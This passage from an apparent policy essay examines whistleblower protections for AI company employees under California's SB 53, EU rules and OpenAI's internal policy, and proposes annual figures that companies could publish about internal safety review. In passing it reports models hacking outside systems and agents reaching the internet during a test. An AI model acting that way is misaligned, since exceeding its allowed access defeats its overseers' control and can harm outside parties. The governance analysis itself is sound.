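Sometimes only the employees who watched a review fail know that it failed. Basu recounts that on the day Trump signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, employees did speak up, but the public learned of their warnings only after the damage.

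California's SB 53 protects some employees in this position. AI developers covered by the law may not punish them for reporting violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share reports with their directors at least every quarter.

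The protection has three important gaps.

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A product engineer who discovers a problem by chance might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would help her if she suspected a crime or another legal violation, but much dangerous conduct in AI is legal.
- The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who sees agents reach the internet during a test may suspect that something is badly wrong without being able to connect it to harm on that scale.
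- Outside evaluators are not on the list of people to whom employees can report. An OpenAI employee who describes a danger to an Apollo researcher at the next desk may therefore have less protection than one who writes to the attorney general.

Korbak and the two other safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say that unclear rules about outsiders were already a problem there. A company that invites assessors on site should tell its staff in writing what they may say to the assessors.

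The European Union's whistleblower rules instead protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, whatever their job. The Commission's AI Office also runs a tool for anonymous reports. As in California, employees have weaker protection if the danger they report does not involve a breach of the law.

Company policies can fill part of the gap. In its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI asks employees to report anything that could create a serious health or safety risk, even if it breaks no law. The policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, prohibits retaliation and includes a section on reporting outside the company. But OpenAI can change the policy, and an employee who is dismissed a few months after reporting a concern may have to prove that the two are connected.

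Good channels also cannot help when nobody recognises the danger, as may have happened with the message board in late May. Protecting employees helps most when someone understands the problem but a manager does not want to hear about it.

### What companies could publish

Companies could make internal review much easier to judge by publishing a few numbers every year. The numbers would not show whether the decisions were right, and a company could inflate some of them by sending trivial cases to its review board. But an external auditor could check them against the minutes, which is a cheap audit with a clear criterion. Annual totals would also reveal nothing about how to build a model or get past its safeguards. A useful list would include:

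- how many systems the review board examined, and how many it should have examined under the company's own rules;
- how many decisions changed as a result, counting delays, added safeguards and cancelled releases separately;
- how often an executive overruled the board, and whether the directors knew before the release;
- how long serious alerts took to reach someone with the authority to stop the work;
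- how many people work only for the board, who appoints them and who sets its budget;
- how many safety concerns employees raised, and how many led to a change;
- how many requests from outside assessors the company refused, and how many of their reports it blocked.
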